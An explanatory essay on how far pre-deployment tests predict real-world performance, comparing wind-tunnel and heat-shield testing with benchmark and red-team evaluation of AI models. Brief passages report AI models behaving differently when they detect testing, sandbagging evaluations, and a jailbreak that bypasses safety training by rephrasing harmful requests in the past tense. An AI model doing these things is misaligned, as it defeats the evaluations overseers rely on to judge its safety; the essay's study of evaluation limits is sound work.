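# How Far Tests Before Deployment Predict the Performance of New Systems in Use

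## What a test before use can and cannot settle

Testing before use means measuring a new system's performance before anyone relies on it. Aircraft makers test a new design before it carries passengers, and AI companies test a new model before they release it. In both fields, someone has to judge whether the system is fit for use before it has a service record, using tests that differ from actual use in ways that may or may not matter.

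The decision to use a new system is seldom a plain yes or no. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a panel's study of US weapons testing, described three choices: start full production, end the programme, or put off the decision and do more testing or development. Programmes rarely ended. The panel knew of only four major systems in 12 years whose cancellation many observers attributed in large part to failure in testing. Usually a failed test led to repairs and another test. The person deciding therefore mostly needs an estimate of how well the system will perform and some idea of how far wrong that estimate could be.

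Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, a major weapon system cannot go beyond a small first production run until it has completed an operational test. This test takes place in the field under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or design documents does not count as an operational test.

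Operating conditions are the full range of loads, environments, users and tasks that a system meets in service. Reduced conditions leave out some of that range. Testers can use a smaller version of the system, lower the load, shorten the run, replace a part with a simulation, simplify the task, or give the controls to experts. Most tests combine several of these, usually for good reason, because a test under full conditions may cost too much, put a crew at risk or destroy the system.

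### The usual tests

A ground test is any test of an aircraft or spacecraft, or of a model or part of one, that does not involve flying. In a wind tunnel, air streams past a stationary model, often much smaller than the real aircraft, while instruments measure the forces on it. An arc jet heats gas with an electric arc and blows it over a sample of heat-shield material to approximate the heating of a spacecraft during reentry. A flight simulator uses aerodynamic data supplied by engineers to compute how an aircraft would respond to the pilot's controls, so a pilot can fly the simulator for a thousand hours without exposing a mistake in those data.

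The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2013), requires a manufacturer to finish the necessary ground tests before flight-testing an aircraft. Most aircraft must then complete at least 300 hours of reliability flights if they have a turbine engine of a type new to certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. Training material from ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, gives the same figures. US federal regulations (eCFR) also require an airline that operates a materially altered aircraft type to complete at least 50 hours of proving flights for each kind of operation it plans. These include flights into airports along its routes, and the airline may not carry ordinary passengers on them.

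A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Developers measure its abilities or conduct before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or money is short, but accepts that they cannot meet every objective.

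In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or automated systems search for inputs that make the model fail or do harm. In a trial with human users, people work with the model in a realistic setting. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* expects both methods to reveal unforeseen effects. Developers report many of their results in a system card, which describes a model and the tests done before its release.

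### Three sources of error

Sampling error comes from having few trials. Repeating the same test gives a slightly different result by chance, and these differences shrink as the number of trials grows. Condition error comes from test conditions that differ from operating conditions, as when a small model in a wind tunnel meets a different airflow from the full-size wing. Usage error comes from real users and tasks that differ in kind or proportion from those in the test. More trials do not reduce condition error or usage error, because each added trial differs from real use in the same way as the earlier ones.

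Suppose a system fails 10 times in 1,000 trials. The estimated failure rate is 1%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. This means that if testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they computed would contain the true failure rate under test conditions. If that true rate is 1% and operating conditions triple it, the rate in service is 3%, well outside the interval. Running 100,000 trials and seeing 1,000 failures would narrow the interval to between 0.94% and 1.06%, but the estimate would still be 1%, a third of the rate in service.

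The extra trials barely reduced the total error. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its standard error plus the square of its bias. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 0.31 percentage points and the bias is 2 points, so the typical total error is 2.02 points. With 100,000 trials, it is 2.00 points. A tester who could run trials under operating conditions would match the first result with about 71 trials and the second with about 73. The 99,000 additional trials under reduced conditions therefore improved the estimate about as much as two more trials under operating conditions would have.

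The example is easier than real testing because it states the factor of three, so a tester could multiply the failure rate in the test by three to estimate the rate in use. In practice the factor is unknown, and the hard part is putting a bound on it. The factor can also be below one. Adversarial testers choose inputs because they are difficult, so the failure rate they record will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

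Usage error can arise even if every trial is faithful. Suppose a system fails on 0.5% of easy tasks and 3% of hard ones. A test with 80% easy tasks gives an overall failure rate of 1%. If real users bring easy and hard tasks in equal numbers, the rate in service is 1.75%. The interval from 1,000 trials just barely contains that figure, but the interval from 100,000 trials does not, so the larger test is more misleading to a reader who treats the interval as the likely range for the rate in service.

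*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States with the official count of first doses. The largest survey drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, although its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. People without a college degree were underrepresented, and the survey's weighting did not correct for education. In April 2021, its weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate of uptake than a simple random sample of 10 people would have. A survey that recruited about 1,000 people more carefully produced intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues could measure these errors because an official count existed, whereas a system that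 has not yet entered service has no equivalent record of its performance in use.

A similar problem arises in AI evaluation, because developers often use one language model as a judge to grade another's output. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a judge that grades the old and new versions of a product with unequal accuracy. The measured improvement is then biased, and adding test tasks only makes the biased figure more precise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the error that comes from the choice of judge and prompt. In simulations and on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, these intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew.

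Messing's remedy is to vary such choices on purpose. On 141 items from the AILuminate safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. A design with three judges and three wordings had a standard error 49% lower than a design with one of each, but cost nine times as much. Part of the condition error then behaves like sampling error, except that it shrinks as judges are added rather than test items. This only works for conditions the tester can vary. If all three judges make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and the tester needs answers known to be right from another source.

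Condition error and usage error need different repairs, so it helps to know which is larger. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) separates them for deployment simulation, a method that replays the openings of real past conversations with an unreleased model. Simulating a model already in service isolates the error of the simulation, and replacing old prompts with ones users sent after release isolates the error from changed usage.

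With AI models, being tested can itself be a source of condition error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two. This problem has no obvious counterpart in an airframe, because a wing bends the same way whether or not the load is part of a test.

### Averages, limits and rare failures

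How much these errors matter depends on what the tester is trying to predict. An average, such as the share of missiles that reach their target or of questions that a model answers correctly, is the easiest thing to estimate from a sample, though it can still be expensive. The National Research Council panel considered a planned purchase of 1,000 missiles that should come within lethal range at least 80% of the time. To estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 90% confidence, the testers would have to fire about 148 missiles, or 15% of the stock, which few defence budgets would allow.

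A benchmark can include many questions, so the greater difficulty is defining which set of questions its average score represents. NIST, in *New Report* (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second has a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample, so two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Neither measure covers tasks of a different kind. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

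An average also doesn't show how failures are spread. NIST found that a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models tended to get a given question either consistently right or consistently wrong. On logic questions, their answers to the same question varied more between attempts. Consistent failures are much easier to work around for a user who can learn which questions to avoid. After more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, researchers at Princeton University called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and measured reliability in twelve other ways.

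A limit is the most a system can do or withstand, such as the load at which a wing breaks or the hardest task a model can complete. In testing for a limit, the choice of conditions usually matters more than the number of trials. A hundred flights at moderate speed reveal little about how an aircraft behaves at its highest speed, but engineers can learn a good deal about a wing's strength by loading a single wing on the ground until it breaks. That result holds for the pattern of load they applied, and a gust in flight may load the wing differently.

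When an AI model completes a task in a test, it can do that task, at least under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have given it a poor prompt or too few tools. Bengio and colleagues add that the model may be sandbagging, or performing worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere, which researchers have observed in experiments. Such a test can therefore establish a minimum level of ability, but a developer who wants to show that a model *cannot* help with something dangerous needs to establish a maximum.

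Rare failures are the hardest to predict from tests, because they will probably not occur during testing. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 flying hours, a 300-hour test programme has about a 3% chance of revealing it, even if the test conditions match service exactly. In a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the same fault would occur about 30 times in the first year. Software can be tested on far larger samples, but the same limit applies. OpenAI warns that a run of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

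Adversarial testers look for failures instead of waiting for them to appear, so they can find weaknesses that no reasonable number of ordinary trials would reach. In one case that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense. But testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places or had too little time or access, and Bengio and colleagues caution against treating such a result as a sign of low risk. Finding a failure shows that it is possible, but not how often ordinary users would run into it, because the testers did not choose their inputs the way users do.

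## Choosing the conditions a ground test must reproduce

Air flows around a small wind-tunnel model in the same pattern as around a full-size aircraft only if certain ratios match. Engineers call this requirement similarity. For most aircraft, the ratios that matter most are the Mach number and the Reynolds number.

The Mach number is the speed of the air past the aircraft divided by the speed of sound. As the Mach number rises, the air compresses more, and near Mach 1 it forms shock waves, which are thin fronts where the pressure jumps. Engineers call speeds between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.2 transonic, because some of the air around the aircraft moves slower than sound and some faster.

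The Reynolds number compares the air's momentum with its viscosity, or stickiness:

Reynolds number = density × speed × length ÷ viscosity

The Reynolds number mainly affects the boundary layer, the thin layer of air slowed by friction with the surface. At a low Reynolds number this layer tends to stay smooth and separate from the surface early, which adds drag and reduces lift, whereas at a high one it usually turns turbulent and stays attached further back.

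An airliner wing that measures 6 metres from front to back, flying at Mach 0.8 and an altitude of 11 kilometres, has a Reynolds number of about 36 million. A 1/50-scale model in the same air at the same speed matches the Mach number, but its Reynolds number is only about 730,000, because the Reynolds number is proportional to length when density, speed and viscosity stay the same. Blowing the air 50 times faster would correct the Reynolds number but raise the Mach number to 40.

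### Partial remedies

Since speed and length are fixed, the tester has to change the gas. Doubling the pressure in the tunnel doubles the density and therefore the Reynolds number. It also doubles the air's force on every part of the model, so a 1/50-scale model at 50 times the pressure would bend badly or break.

Cooling the gas avoids this problem. Nitrogen at 120 kelvin is 2.5 times as dense as at 300 kelvin and less than half as viscous. Sound travels more slowly in cold gas, so the flow needs only 63% of the speed to reach the same Mach number. Together these changes multiply the Reynolds number by about 3.5. A paper in AGARD's *Ground/Flight Test Techniques and Correlation* (1983), the proceedings of a NATO research group, gives a factor of 4. The force on the model stays the same because, at a given Mach number, it depends on gas pressure, not temperature.

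Cryogenic tunnels combine cold nitrogen with high pressure. The designers of NASA's National Transonic Facility in Virginia aimed for a Reynolds number of 120 million at Mach 1, according to a status report in *Wind-Tunnel/Flight Correlation* (McKinney and Baals, eds., 1982). Engineers can also change the Reynolds number and the load on the model separately in such a tunnel, so they can distinguish the effects of scale from those of the model bending.

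Several mismatches remain even there. A full-size wing bends and twists in flight, but a solid metal model bends by a different amount. The model hangs on a support, or sting, that disturbs the air behind it. The tunnel has walls, and its air is noisier and more turbulent than the air in the open sky. To measure the effect of this noise and turbulence, researchers tested the same slender cone in some 23 tunnels and also flew it on an aircraft. The boundary layer became turbulent at quite different Reynolds numbers from one tunnel to another.

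Different tunnels can therefore give different results for the same model. Frank Steinle of NASA, writing in McKinney and Baals's volume, compared measurements of a model of the C-5A, a very large military freighter, from three American tunnels. The coefficient for the force along the body differed by at least 0.0008. Corrections for pressure gradients and turbulence reduced the difference to 0.0004 or less. Such a difference shows that at least one tunnel has a condition error, but tunnels can give the same results and still not match flight.

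A tester who cannot match the Reynolds number can try to imitate its effect. A common method is to glue a strip of glass beads or grit near the front of the model, which makes the boundary layer turbulent as it would be at full size. But the strip also adds drag of its own, which introduces an error. Tests in two tunnels measured different drag for the C-141, another military transport, and John Paterson of Lockheed attributed most of the difference to the strips, which were a wide band of grit in one test and a narrow band of sparse beads in the other.

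Another method is to learn how a quantity changes with Reynolds number and extrapolate. This works well for friction on a smooth surface, which changes gradually, but is riskier where the flow separates. On the C-141's wing, flow separation at the tunnel's low Reynolds numbers moved the shock wave, which changed the lift and the pitching moment (the tendency of the nose to rise or fall). Lockheed's engineers later found a measure of the separation that, for several different wings, followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the Reynolds number. They could then use tunnel data to estimate the pressures on a new wing at flight scale, provided that the wing followed the same line.

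### The missing data near the speed of sound

In the 1940s, wind tunnels could not supply data at transonic speeds, those near the speed of sound. A model narrows the passage, so air speeds up as it flows past. Once the air at the narrowest point reaches the speed of sound, adding power no longer speeds up the air approaching the model, a condition called choking. Shock waves from the model also reflected off the walls back onto it, whereas in open air they would have travelled away. Tunnels running well above the speed of sound worked smoothly, so engineers could test at speeds below and above the transonic range but not within it.

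Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the predecessor of NASA, looked for ways around the tunnel's limits. They dropped heavy, bomb-shaped bodies carrying experimental wings and tails from aircraft. Time's *Transonic Model* reported that these usually passed the speed of sound in a fall from 40,000 feet. Course notes from Virginia Tech list other stopgaps: bumps on the tunnel floor to speed up the air locally, small models on the wing of an aircraft in flight, and models on rockets. These methods gave real transonic flow, but on small bodies and often for only a few seconds.

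Data on a full-size aircraft with a pilot had to come from flight. The X-1 rocket plane was a research instrument conceived mainly by the NACA engineer John Stack, according to NASA's *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture*. On 14 October 1947 it reached Mach 1.06 and stayed above the speed of sound for about 20 seconds.

Its designers expected the elevator, the hinged flap on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, to lose much of its power near Mach 1, but they did not know how much. The NACA therefore insisted that the pilot also be able to tilt the whole horizontal tail. Flight data later showed that at Mach 1 the elevator was only a twentieth as effective as the movable tail (Saltzman and Ayers, 1995, *Selected Examples of NACA/NASA Supersonic Flight Research*). The movable tail compensated for a loss of control that the engineers had correctly predicted but could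 not measure in advance.

Between 1946 and 1948, Stack and colleagues at NACA's Langley laboratory cut slots in the tunnel walls, which let some of the air move outward around the model. In *NACA Transonic Wind-Tunnel Test Sections*, Wright and Ward showed in theory that suitable slots could cancel a model's blockage at subsonic speeds, and their tests confirmed it. The tunnel did not choke, and they could take it past Mach 1 just by adding power. Engineers then used flight data from the X-1 and its successors to check the new tunnels.

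Slots did not entirely remove the influence of the walls. *Effect of blockage ratio on drag and pressure distributions* describes tests of 13 models in two tunnels at speeds up to Mach 1.02. The walls still affected the readings when the model filled only about 0.03% of the tunnel's cross-section, a tenth of the share that engineers had previously considered safe. A model that small has a very low Reynolds number, so near Mach 1, shrinking the model to reduce wall interference increases the error from the mismatch in Reynolds number.

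### What tunnels have predicted well and badly

The XB-70, an American experimental bomber built to cruise at Mach 3, shows how much this remaining gap could matter. In *Wind-Tunnel/Flight Correlation Study of Aerodynamic Characteristics*, Arnaiz, Peterson and Daugherty compared the aircraft's flight measurements with predictions from a 0.03-scale model at 14 flight conditions, from Mach 0.76 to Mach 2.56. They estimated the combined uncertainty of the tunnel data, the flight data and the calculation at about 7% of drag. Predicted and measured drag agreed within that margin at about half the points.

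The aircraft's manufacturer had shaped the model for cruising speed, where the predicted drag was within 5% of the value measured in level flight. The prediction was about 10% too low at Mach 1.18 and 27% too low at Mach 1.06. The predicted elevator angle for level flight at Mach 1.06 was wrong by 12 degrees, about 30% of the available control. The engineers had no tunnel data between Mach 0.95 and Mach 1.2 because they expected interference from the walls and reflected shocks. They had filled the gap using measurements from either side and their knowledge of how other aircraft behaved.

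Much of the error in the predicted drag came from the error in the predicted elevator angle, because deflecting the elevator adds drag. When the engineers used the measured angles in the calculation, about a third of the discrepancy in drag remained. An uncertainty estimate that considered drag alone would therefore have left out the main source of the error.

Forecasters before a first flight would have had a harder task, because the manufacturer built this model after the flights and gave it the calculated shape of the aircraft in cruise. Engineers also measured 852 rivet heads, steps, patches and other rough spots on the real aircraft to estimate their drag. For base drag, which comes from low pressure behind the blunt rear of the aircraft, they used the value measured in flight instead of predicting it. Saltzman and Ayers show that the manufacturer's earlier estimates of this pressure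 had been poor over most of the supersonic range.

The X-15, a later rocket plane, was a much easier case. It was stiff and simple in shape, and because it could coast with its engine off, engineers could find its drag without subtracting an uncertain thrust. Predictions from a 1/15-scale model, adjusted for Reynolds number, agreed well with flight at Mach 2.5 and Mach 3. The comparison again had to leave out base drag, which made up over 30% of the drag at zero lift, because the sting distorted it.

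Large transport aircraft have given some of the best results below the speed of sound. Paterson reported that predictions of the C-5A's profile drag, the part due mainly to friction and the shape of the airframe, came within 1% or 3% of the flight value at Mach 0.7, depending on the method of calculation. The predicted Mach number at which its drag begins to climb steeply was off by only 0.001, though the prediction of the smaller rise before that point was noticeably wrong.

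The record for airliners is less reassuring. The AGARD conference organisers noted that predicted drag for twelve American commercial aircraft was as likely to be too high as too low. If the predictions had always been 5% low, a manufacturer could have added 5% to the next one. Because the errors went in both directions, the manufacturer has to allow for a range of drag values instead.

Better tunnels can remove some of this uncertainty. Stojanowski and Germain (2008), in *The FALCON 7X*, tested a 1/16-scale model of a business jet in a European cryogenic tunnel at its flight Reynolds number. The results matched flight well for lift, for pitching moment except at high lift, and for the onset of buffet, the shaking that occurs when flow separates from the wing. Because the model's wing bent differently from the real one, the engineers used cameras to track dots on the model, calculated the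 results for a rigid wing, and then added the effect of the real aircraft's bending. This test also took place after the first flight, so it checked the method rather than forecasting the aircraft's performance.

Whether an error matters depends on the margin in the design. The XB-70 had little thrust to spare near Mach 1.06, and on one unusually warm day it could not accelerate past that speed until it had burned off a large amount of fuel. The F-15 fighter's tail was clearly less effective in flight than in the tunnel at subsonic and transonic speeds, but Larry Niedling of the aircraft's manufacturer found no significant effect on its performance. An aerodynamicist can report the size of the likely error, but someone who knows the whole design has to judge how much error the aircraft can tolerate.

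### Why differences can be easier to predict

Manufacturers often want to know which of two designs is better, and by how much. If the tunnel walls and the sting that holds the model make every drag reading 10 counts too low, subtracting one wing's reading from another's cancels the error and gives the correct difference. This is why engineers commonly trust differences more than absolute values.

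The argument holds only if the errors in the two readings are strongly correlated, meaning that they tend to be high or low together. Hemsch and Walker, in *The Crucial Role of Error Correlation for Uncertainty Modeling*, give the relation for two readings with equally large errors:

error of the difference = error of one reading × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

Here "error" means the standard deviation, a measure of how large the error typically is. If the correlation is zero, the difference has 1.41 times the error of a single reading. At 0.5 the errors are equal, so subtracting brings no improvement. Hemsch and Walker conclude that the correlation must be about 0.8 or more for a substantial benefit. At 0.8 the difference still has 63% of the error of a single reading.

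Suppose a new wing appears to save 5 counts of drag compared with the old one, and the reading for each wing has a typical error of 10 counts. If the errors in the two readings have a correlation of 0.95, the saving has an error of 3.2 counts, so it is probably real but far from certain. If the correlation is only 0.5, the error is 10 counts, twice the saving.

Hemsch and Walker needed such a figure for Ares I, a NASA rocket whose Reynolds numbers in flight were 10 to 100 times those in the wind tunnel. Its engineers used a computer model of the airflow to calculate the change from tunnel to flight, and added it to the tunnel data. The model's results differed from the tunnel data by much more than the change it predicted, so the correction was useful only if the model's errors largely cancelled when its tunnel result was subtracted from its flight result.

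Hemsch and Walker had no data to test this directly, so they compared two computer models at both Reynolds numbers. They found correlations from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the force or moment. At 0.63, the difference between the values at the two Reynolds numbers has 86% as much error as one value alone. These correlations may overstate how well the method works, because both models treated turbulence in the same way and the comparison would not reveal any error they shared. Hemsch and Walker also knew of no quantitative evidence for strong correlation in wind-tunnel testing, where the method is routine. Checking for it is expensive because each point needs four measurements.

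The assumption is most plausible for small changes that don't alter the general flow pattern, such as a slightly different fairing. It is weakest when one design has a problem in the tunnel that the other lacks. If engineers had compared the C-141's wing with one whose flow stayed attached at low Reynolds number, the error from the misplaced shock would have affected only one reading and so would not have cancelled.

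### The Orion heat shield

For the heat shield of Orion, NASA's capsule for carrying crews around the Moon, how the heating changed over several minutes mattered more than the Mach and Reynolds numbers. The shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, which protects the capsule by charring and wearing away. As the Avcoat chars, gas forms inside it and normally escapes through the char.

Orion flew around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I in late 2022. It returned by a skip entry, in which it dipped into the upper atmosphere, used its lift to rise out again, and then made its final descent. This gave NASA more choice about where it landed. Afterwards, engineers found more than 100 places where the heat shield had worn away in a way they had not expected, with pieces of char cracking and breaking off.

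NASA had tested the skip on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule met. In those tests, a porous char formed and let the gas out. In flight, the heating fell between the two dips into the atmosphere. Heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas, but the porous char formed more slowly, so the gas could not escape and pressure built up until the material cracked.

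Testing at a higher heating rate is cautious only if the danger grows steadily with heating. Many kinds of failure do follow this pattern. A wing that survives one and a half times its expected load, for example, will normally survive the expected load. But the pressure in the Avcoat depended on how fast gas formed and how fast it escaped, and stronger heating increased both, so the pressure did not rise steadily with heating. The worst case lay below the heating rate of the tests, and adding a further safety margin would have moved them even further from it. Engineers who test only the extremes can miss a failure of this kind, just as tunnel data on either side of Mach 1 gave a poor estimate of the XB-70's drag in between.

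The evidence for NASA's explanation is strong. Engineers took about 200 samples from the recovered shield and ran 121 tests in eight campaigns. The few areas of the shield that were more permeable than the rest before the flight did not crack. When the engineers used an improved arc jet in California to reproduce the milder heating measured in flight, the same cracking appeared. They also tested a block with a permeable half and a non-permeable half under the same heating. An independent review team agreed about the cause.

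Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, attributed the failure not only to the choice of heating rate but also to changes in the recipe for Avcoat and the shape of the blocks, and to a loss of knowledge since the Apollo programme had used the material. He said in a briefing reported in The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) that small errors had accumulated and "led to our inability to predict this in ground tests."

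NASA could change the heat shield's material or the way the capsule re-entered the atmosphere. In December 2024 it chose to fly the first crew, on Artemis II, with the existing shield and a shorter entry. Limiting the distance flown during entry to 1,775 nautical miles would reduce the time the shield spent in the harmful temperature range, but it also removed about half of each launch window. NASA argued that the cabin on Artemis I had stayed at a comfortable temperature and that a crew would have been safe.

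The decision to put people behind the same shield was open to serious objections. Seven months earlier, in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), NASA's inspector general had called the damage a significant risk to the crew and urged the agency to understand its cause before launch. The report also warned that changes to a design or its operation can have side effects, and that unless NASA understood these, it would struggle to ensure that a fix reduced the danger. A NASA official replied, as SpaceNews reported, that ground tests had already recreated the char loss. However, the agency did not yet know why it happened.

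Identifying the cause answered only part of this criticism, because no Orion had flown the shorter entry from the Moon, and NASA's confidence in it again rested on ground tests and calculation. The new tests did have an important advantage over the old ones, because the engineers now had measurements from a real entry and had shown that their equipment could reproduce the damage it caused.

Artemis II returned with its four astronauts in April 2026. NASA found nine spots of char loss on the heat shield, compared with 103 after Artemis I. Engineers had changed the condition they thought caused the damage, so the large drop is good evidence that their explanation was right. The safe return is much weaker evidence about the chance of a serious failure, because a single flight would probably have returned safely even if that chance were one in twenty.

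NASA has also changed the heat shield material for Artemis III, using blocks of uniformly permeable Avcoat. That mission will stay in low Earth orbit, so its capsule will re-enter at about 8 kilometres per second, compared with about 11 on a return from the Moon. The new shield's first flight will therefore be less severe than a lunar return. Artemis IV, the programme's first lunar landing mission, is not due until 2028.

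## Setting error bounds before a first flight: the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle carried a crew on its first flight to orbit, in April 1981. Makers of a new aircraft usually begin with slow flights and increase the speed as results come in, but NASA could not do this with a return from orbit. The Orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle that held the crew, entered appreciable air at about Mach 27 and then had to slow through every lower speed as it glided to a runway. Its designers therefore had to estimate in advance how wrong their aerodynamic predictions might be, and to show that the Orbiter would stay under control if they were that wrong.

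The predictions came mainly from wind tunnels. Young, Underwood and colleagues, in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*, report that engineers had tested 101 models for about 46,000 hours by the time of the first flight. Even with that much testing, engineers could not tell how far tunnel results as a whole differed from flight.

That difference mattered because the Orbiter was unstable during part of its descent and depended on a computerised flight control system, which moved the control surfaces and fired small thrusters to keep it steady. The elevons, hinged flaps along the back of the wings, worked as an elevator when they moved together and as ailerons, which roll the vehicle, when they moved in opposite directions. A body flap below the engines helped hold the nose at the right angle. If the ailerons rolled the Orbiter the opposite way from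 what the designers had assumed, every correction the computer made with them would increase the error.

### Where the bounds came from

The Shuttle programme used two sets of error bounds. The wider bounds, called variations, were the largest errors the engineers thought credible, based on how far off predictions for earlier aircraft had been. The engineers based the narrower bounds, called tolerances, on how closely repeated wind-tunnel tests agreed.

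In *Correlation of Predicted and Flight Derived Stability and Control Derivatives*, Weil and Powers (1981) describe how they derived the variations, mostly for speeds below Mach 3. They used aircraft that shared some features with the Orbiter and had both tunnel predictions and flight measurements. For each coefficient, such as the amount of roll from one degree of aileron, they subtracted the predicted value from the flight value, using only data within 5 degrees of the aircraft's normal angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Then they plotted the differences against Mach number and drew limits around them. They expressed the differences as percentages, except where a predicted value could be close to zero, when they used the plain difference.

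Some of the limits were wider above the prediction than below it. Ailerons had tended to be stronger in flight than predicted, so the limits for roll from the ailerons were 40% above the prediction and 25% below it. The limits for yaw from the rudder were 50% above and 25% below. The designers needed both limits because a weak control may fail to steady the vehicle, and an unexpectedly strong one can make the control system overcorrect and start an oscillation.

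Much of this required judgement, starting with the choice of aircraft. None had the Orbiter's combination of a thick delta wing, a large blunt body and a single tail fin. The XB-70 bomber, for example, had a thin wing and two fins. Weil and Powers also included lifting bodies, stubby experimental craft that get their lift from the fuselage, though they admitted these were delta-shaped only "by a stretch of the imagination". They reasoned that errors for such extreme shapes would be at least as large as the Orbiter's.

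They also chose to leave out some errors. They disregarded the XB-70's error in elevator angle at Mach 1.06, and limits of 4 degrees then enclosed all but one of the remaining points. They discounted some of the Concorde airliner's rudder data, which fell outside their limits, because they had read the data from a coarse graph and the prediction included a very large correction for bending of the structure. For loss of directional stability near Mach 1, they set the limit at 0.0014, although some lifting bodies had reached 0.0016 or 0.0017.

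Each of these choices is defensible. The XB-70 prediction, for instance, relied on interpolation across a gap in the tunnel data, whereas the Orbiter's engineers had data at those speeds. But people can usually find something unusual about a large error if they look hard enough, and removing such errors one by one from a small sample makes the bounds too narrow. NASA, the Air Force and the manufacturer appointed a joint team to agree on the final variations. This reduced the influence of any one person's opinion, but the team still had few aircraft to compare.

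The tolerances served a different purpose, which was to help engineers design a control system that would still work after reasonable changes in the aerodynamic data. NASA had frozen the Orbiter's basic design in 1972, but its shape and control system both then needed significant changes, so engineers designed the two in parallel. To find out how much the data might change, they repeated tests with different models, tunnels and test teams. In one comparison, three models in four tunnels gave pitching-moment coefficients (the pitching moment scaled for the size of the vehicle and the pressure of the oncoming air) that differed by up to about 0.006. Young and colleagues describe the tolerances as the minimum error to expect.

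The distinction between tolerances and variations was weaker at high speed. Above about Mach 3, engineers lacked suitable flight data, so they usually multiplied the tolerances by 1.5 and called the result variations. The supposed worst-case errors for most of the Orbiter's speed range were therefore based on how closely results from different wind tunnels agreed. Those results can agree even when every tunnel omits the same feature of real flight, and there was no particular reason to expect a factor of 1.5 to cover the resulting error.

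The engineers knew of one such feature. At very high speed, the shock wave in front of the Orbiter heats the air so much that its molecules vibrate strongly and break apart. No tunnel at the time could reproduce this properly, and in 1974 the computer programs could not handle the Orbiter's shape reliably. The calculations suggested that the hot air would push the nose up, so the engineers added what they considered a conservative allowance to the nose-up side of the bounds but left the prediction unchanged.

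NASA made one partial check before the first orbital flight. In 1977 it released a test Orbiter from the back of a Boeing 747 and let it glide to a landing. Weil and Powers found that the errors in the Orbiter's coefficients were within their limits and smaller than in earlier aircraft programmes. However, those flights did not reach transonic speeds, where some of the largest errors usually occur.

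### Combining errors

Nine coefficients described how the Orbiter rolled and yawed, three each for the ailerons, the rudder and sideslip (air coming from one side of the nose). Setting each coefficient to its upper or lower limit gives 512 combinations for every flight condition, far too many for pilots to try in a simulator.

In a worst-on-worst analysis, engineers set every error to its limit and choose the most harmful combination of signs. They don't need to know any probabilities, and a control system that can handle this case has a good margin. However, the case may be physically implausible. Air from the side pushes on the tail fin and makes the vehicle both yaw and roll, so an error in predicting that push is likely to affect both the yaw and roll coefficients. An analysis that treats the two errors as unrelated may combine values that would rarely occur together.

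Gamble, Cooke and colleagues, in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties*, describe an alternative for pairs of related errors. Let x and y be the two errors, each divided by its limit, and let r be the correlation between them. The engineers set the limits at three standard deviations and considered only combinations inside this ellipse:

(x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²) = 1

The combination is inside the ellipse if the result is below 1 and outside if it is above 1. The ellipse is called a 99-percentile ellipse because, if the errors follow a bell curve, about 1 combination in 100 falls outside it.

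Suppose each error is 0.7 of its limit. With no correlation, the left side is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, just inside the ellipse, whether the errors have the same sign or opposite signs. With a correlation of 0.9, errors of the same sign give (0.98 − 0.882) ÷ 0.19, or about 0.52, which is well inside. Errors of opposite signs give (0.98 + 0.882) ÷ 0.19, or 9.8, which is far outside.

A high correlation therefore removes cases with errors of opposite sign but hardly relaxes the test for errors of the same sign. At a correlation of 0.9, two errors can both reach 97% of their limits before leaving the ellipse if they have the same sign, but only 22% if they have opposite signs.

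The assumed correlation is therefore important, and the engineers took it from wind-tunnel tests, not from flight. Weil and Powers expected errors in the rudder's effects on roll and yaw to be almost completely correlated, but data from the lifting bodies showed considerable scatter. If the real correlation is weaker than the assumed one, the ellipse excludes combinations that could occur. NASA reduced this danger by using worst-on-worst cases when designing the control system and using the ellipses only for formal verification.

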